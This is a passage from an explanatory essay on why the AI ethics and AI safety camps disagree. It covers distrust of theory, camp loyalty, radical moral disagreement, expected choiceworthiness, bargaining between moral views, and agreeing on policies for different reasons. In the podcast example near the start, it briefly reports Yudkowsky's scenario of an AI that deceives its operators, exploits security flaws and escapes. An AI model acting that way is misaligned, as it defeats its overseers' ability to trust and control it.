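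Some people also distrust any argument that rests mainly on theory. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) notes that concern about advanced AI attracts a disproportionate number of philosophers and cosmologists, who are used to reasoning about things nobody has observed. Many AI researchers prefer systems they can build and test, and some have avoided more speculative work for fear of losing respectability. Roytburg and Miller report distrust of the ethics field too, with engineers finding some of its calls for justice too vague to put into practice.

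In one example from the podcast data, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that warnings of extinction are not science because they contain no testable predictions, while Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which an AI deceives its operators, finds security flaws and escapes. The models classed the root disagreement, which was about testability, as factual. In a few other cases, where the models' labels did not fit the scheme, Koçak and colleagues counted disputes about whether probability estimates are valid as disputes about values. They acknowledge that their scheme has no separate category for disagreement about what counts as evidence.

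This disagreement is partly about facts, so evidence can bear on it. Historians could collect warnings based on theory alone, written before anyone had built the technology in question, and count how many came true. They would have to include forgotten warnings, since people are more likely to remember the correct ones.

### Loyalty to a camp

People may also defend a position because their colleagues hold it. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of collaborations within one field from 83.1% to 90.7%. A researcher who rarely works with anyone from the other field has few chances to hear its best arguments. But specialists in many subjects work mostly with each other without being hostile to outsiders, so these figures are weak evidence that people hold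 their positions out of loyalty to colleagues.

Podcast guests who work in industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. They may have been protecting their employers, or they may have known more about how companies handle risks.

Public quarrels can make a division worse. Stix and Maas cite a 2003 debate between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which media coverage helped turn into a caricature of the whole field. They worry that officials who see AI researchers quarrelling will treat them as rival interest groups rather than experts. Koçak and colleagues fear that disagreements now mainly about causes and forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence would do little to resolve.

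An experiment could measure people's loyalty to their own camp. Researchers could show members of both camps the same argument for auditing hiring software, telling a random half that it came from an AI ethics institute and the rest that it came from an organisation working on extinction risk. If people rated the argument higher when it seemed to come from their own side, loyalty would explain part of the disagreement.

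### Whether fully informed people would agree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope to achieve. The dispute between longtermist and present-focused camps would be radical if it persisted even when both had all the evidence and no loyalties. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, tend to doubt that much disagreement is radical.

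Some argue that certain moral disagreements are only apparent. Two societies may judge polygamy differently because they live in different conditions, even though they accept the same basic principles. Similarly, a donor who funds work on extinction and a regulator who enforces discrimination law may agree about what each should do.

Other disagreements come from different factual beliefs, for example about the effects of the death penalty. Moral realists attribute still others to self-interest, prejudice or too little systematic reflection. Derek Parfit added that secular moral philosophy was still relatively young, so it was too early to give up on agreement.

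A few researchers have looked for real cases of radical moral disagreement. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt reported that the Hopi people and white Americans differed in basic moral attitudes, and that he could not trace this to different beliefs about the facts. Later, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why certain kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. They argued that settlers had brought this culture from herding regions, where a reputation for revenge protected their cattle. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively suggest that this disagreement might survive ideal conditions. Critics reply that the people in the study may never have examined their moral beliefs systematically.

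Philosophers have examined their values, and they still disagree about how much future people should count. Many use reflective equilibrium, adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* argues that this method is unlikely to bring everyone to the same view. Two careful people who start from different views can each reach a consistent position and still disagree.

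Nobody can yet estimate how much moral disagreement is radical, because philosophers have no agreed list of the failings that ideal conditions would remove. For example, they disagree about whether emotion is one of these failings. A person's anger about a wrongful arrest might distort their judgement of priorities, or it might help them see how serious the injustice is.

Lasting disagreement would not show that both camps are right, or that neither is. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many philosophers defend the thesis that if some moral disagreements would persist among rational and fully informed people, there are no objective moral facts. *An Alternative to Relativism* argues instead that people can accept that such disagreements are possible without concluding that moral truth varies from person to person. If that is right, one side could be mistaken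 about future people even though no evidence or argument would ever persuade it.

### Weighing moral views by confidence

A regulator has to act before philosophers resolve these questions. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose one approach. They argue that when moral views are comparable, people should choose the option with the highest "expected choiceworthiness". To calculate this, people score each option on each view, multiply each score by their confidence in that view, and add up the results.

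Suppose an official faces the earlier choice between policy A, which saves 1,000 lives this year, and policy B, which cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. The official is 99% confident that only people now alive count, and 1% confident that 100 trillion future people count fully.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved if only people now alive count (99%) | 1,000 | 80 |
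| Lives saved if future people count fully (1%) | 1,000 | 1,000,080 |
| Average, weighted by confidence | 1,000 | 10,080 |

The official should choose B by a wide margin, even though they are almost sure that the case for it rests on a moral mistake. A is the better choice only if the official's confidence that future people count is below 0.092%.

This is the fanaticism problem again, except that the small probability is now that a moral view is true, rather than that an event will happen. The view that assigns the largest numbers decides almost everything. Rescaling the views could avoid this. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a method called variance voting, which gives every view the same spread of scores. With only two policies, this makes the gap between A and B equally large on both views, so the official follows whichever view seems more likely to be true. The confidence needed to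 choose B rises from 0.092% to 50%.

No experiment can show which scale is right. Defenders of the first calculation can argue that both views value a present life equally, so there is nothing to rescale, while defenders of the second can argue that the official should not have to act on a view that is 99% likely to be false. The method is also hard to apply to an official who thinks that compensating victims is a duty that comes before everything else, because that view includes no measure of how many lives the duty is worth. And officials who start with different confidence in each view may still choose different policies.

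### Bargaining between moral views

An official who is torn between moral views could imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the official's confidence in it. The delegates then bargain, so present-focused delegates might accept limits on publishing dangerous biological research in return for a right to appeal against automated decisions. A view with 1% of the seats cannot take over the whole budget just because an enormous amount would be at stake if it were true.

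Real camps can bargain in the same way, and Koçak and colleagues mention bargaining as one response to disagreements that come from values. But the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose two equally large groups must divide £100 million. If failure means an even split, each can hold out for about £50 million. If failure means repeating last year's split, in which one group received £95 million, that group has little reason to give anything up. The choice of fallback decides much of the outcome, and the two sides may disagree about which fallback is fair.

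Some people will also refuse to bargain. Someone who believes the state owes compensation to the people it wrongly accused of fraud will not give up that claim in exchange for a better AI testing programme. And people in the year 2500 cannot take part, so someone alive today would have to decide how much weight their interests deserve, which is what the camps disagreed about in the first place.

### Agreeing on policies for different reasons

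Judges can agree on a ruling without agreeing on why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Stix and Maas recommend such agreements for AI policy when action is urgent and the theoretical disagreement looks unlikely to end soon. They credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

Stix and Maas give limits on AI systems that monitor and manipulate people as an example of a policy both sides could support. A present-focused campaigner may support them to protect citizens' privacy and independence, and a longtermist may support them because a government could use such systems to lock in its values for centuries. Stix and Maas see similar room for agreement on military AI, disinformation, and norms about publishing research that people could misuse.

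They also cite the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. But those scientists already agreed on what they wanted governments to do, so although their success shows the value of a common policy goal, it does not show that people who rank risks differently can find one.

Stix and Maas recognise several weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement can break down without warning because nobody has worked out how far it extends. For example, both camps could support a law that makes companies report AI incidents, then disagree as soon as the agency has to decide which reports to investigate first. An early compromise can also end a discussion too soon, when continuing it would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a slogan, such as "developers should be responsible", that commits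 nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be much harder to misread.

Baum proposes that everyone who wants AI to benefit society should form one faction, whichever effects they care about most, and try to win over researchers who develop AI purely for its intellectual interest. To illustrate this, he rewrote a newspaper article by the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who had called worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination. In his version, the distraction is the celebration of AI as a scientific triumph, and both discrimination and extinction are reasons for concern.

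He suggests that the new faction could promote concern for society among AI researchers, study technical problems that affect both present and future systems, and bring more AI experts into government. Ethics and safety researchers already share some of these technical problems. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who want transparent decisions and safety researchers who want to understand a model's inner workings are both trying to learn how opaque systems work. Yet fewer than one in ten of the papers they examined used keywords from both fields.

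Baum accepts that members of his new faction would still disagree about which effects to focus on, and regards this as normal politics. He also favours laws worded generally so that they will not go out of date, such as a requirement to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. To apply that rule, a regulator would first have to decide how to compare a fairer system with a safer one.

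Neither proposal specifies how a regulator should divide a fixed budget. Both camps may want audits and model testing and still disagree about which should get the next £10 million. They could make a temporary deal more precise by fixing each programme's budget for three years and agreeing in advance which results would lead them to move money from one to the other. A present-focused official might accept a shift towards testing if testers kept finding dangerous faults that companies then fixed. A longtermist might accept a shift towards audits if each audit prevented far more harm than expected. They would have to agree on what each programme should measure, even if they still disagreed about how much future people count.
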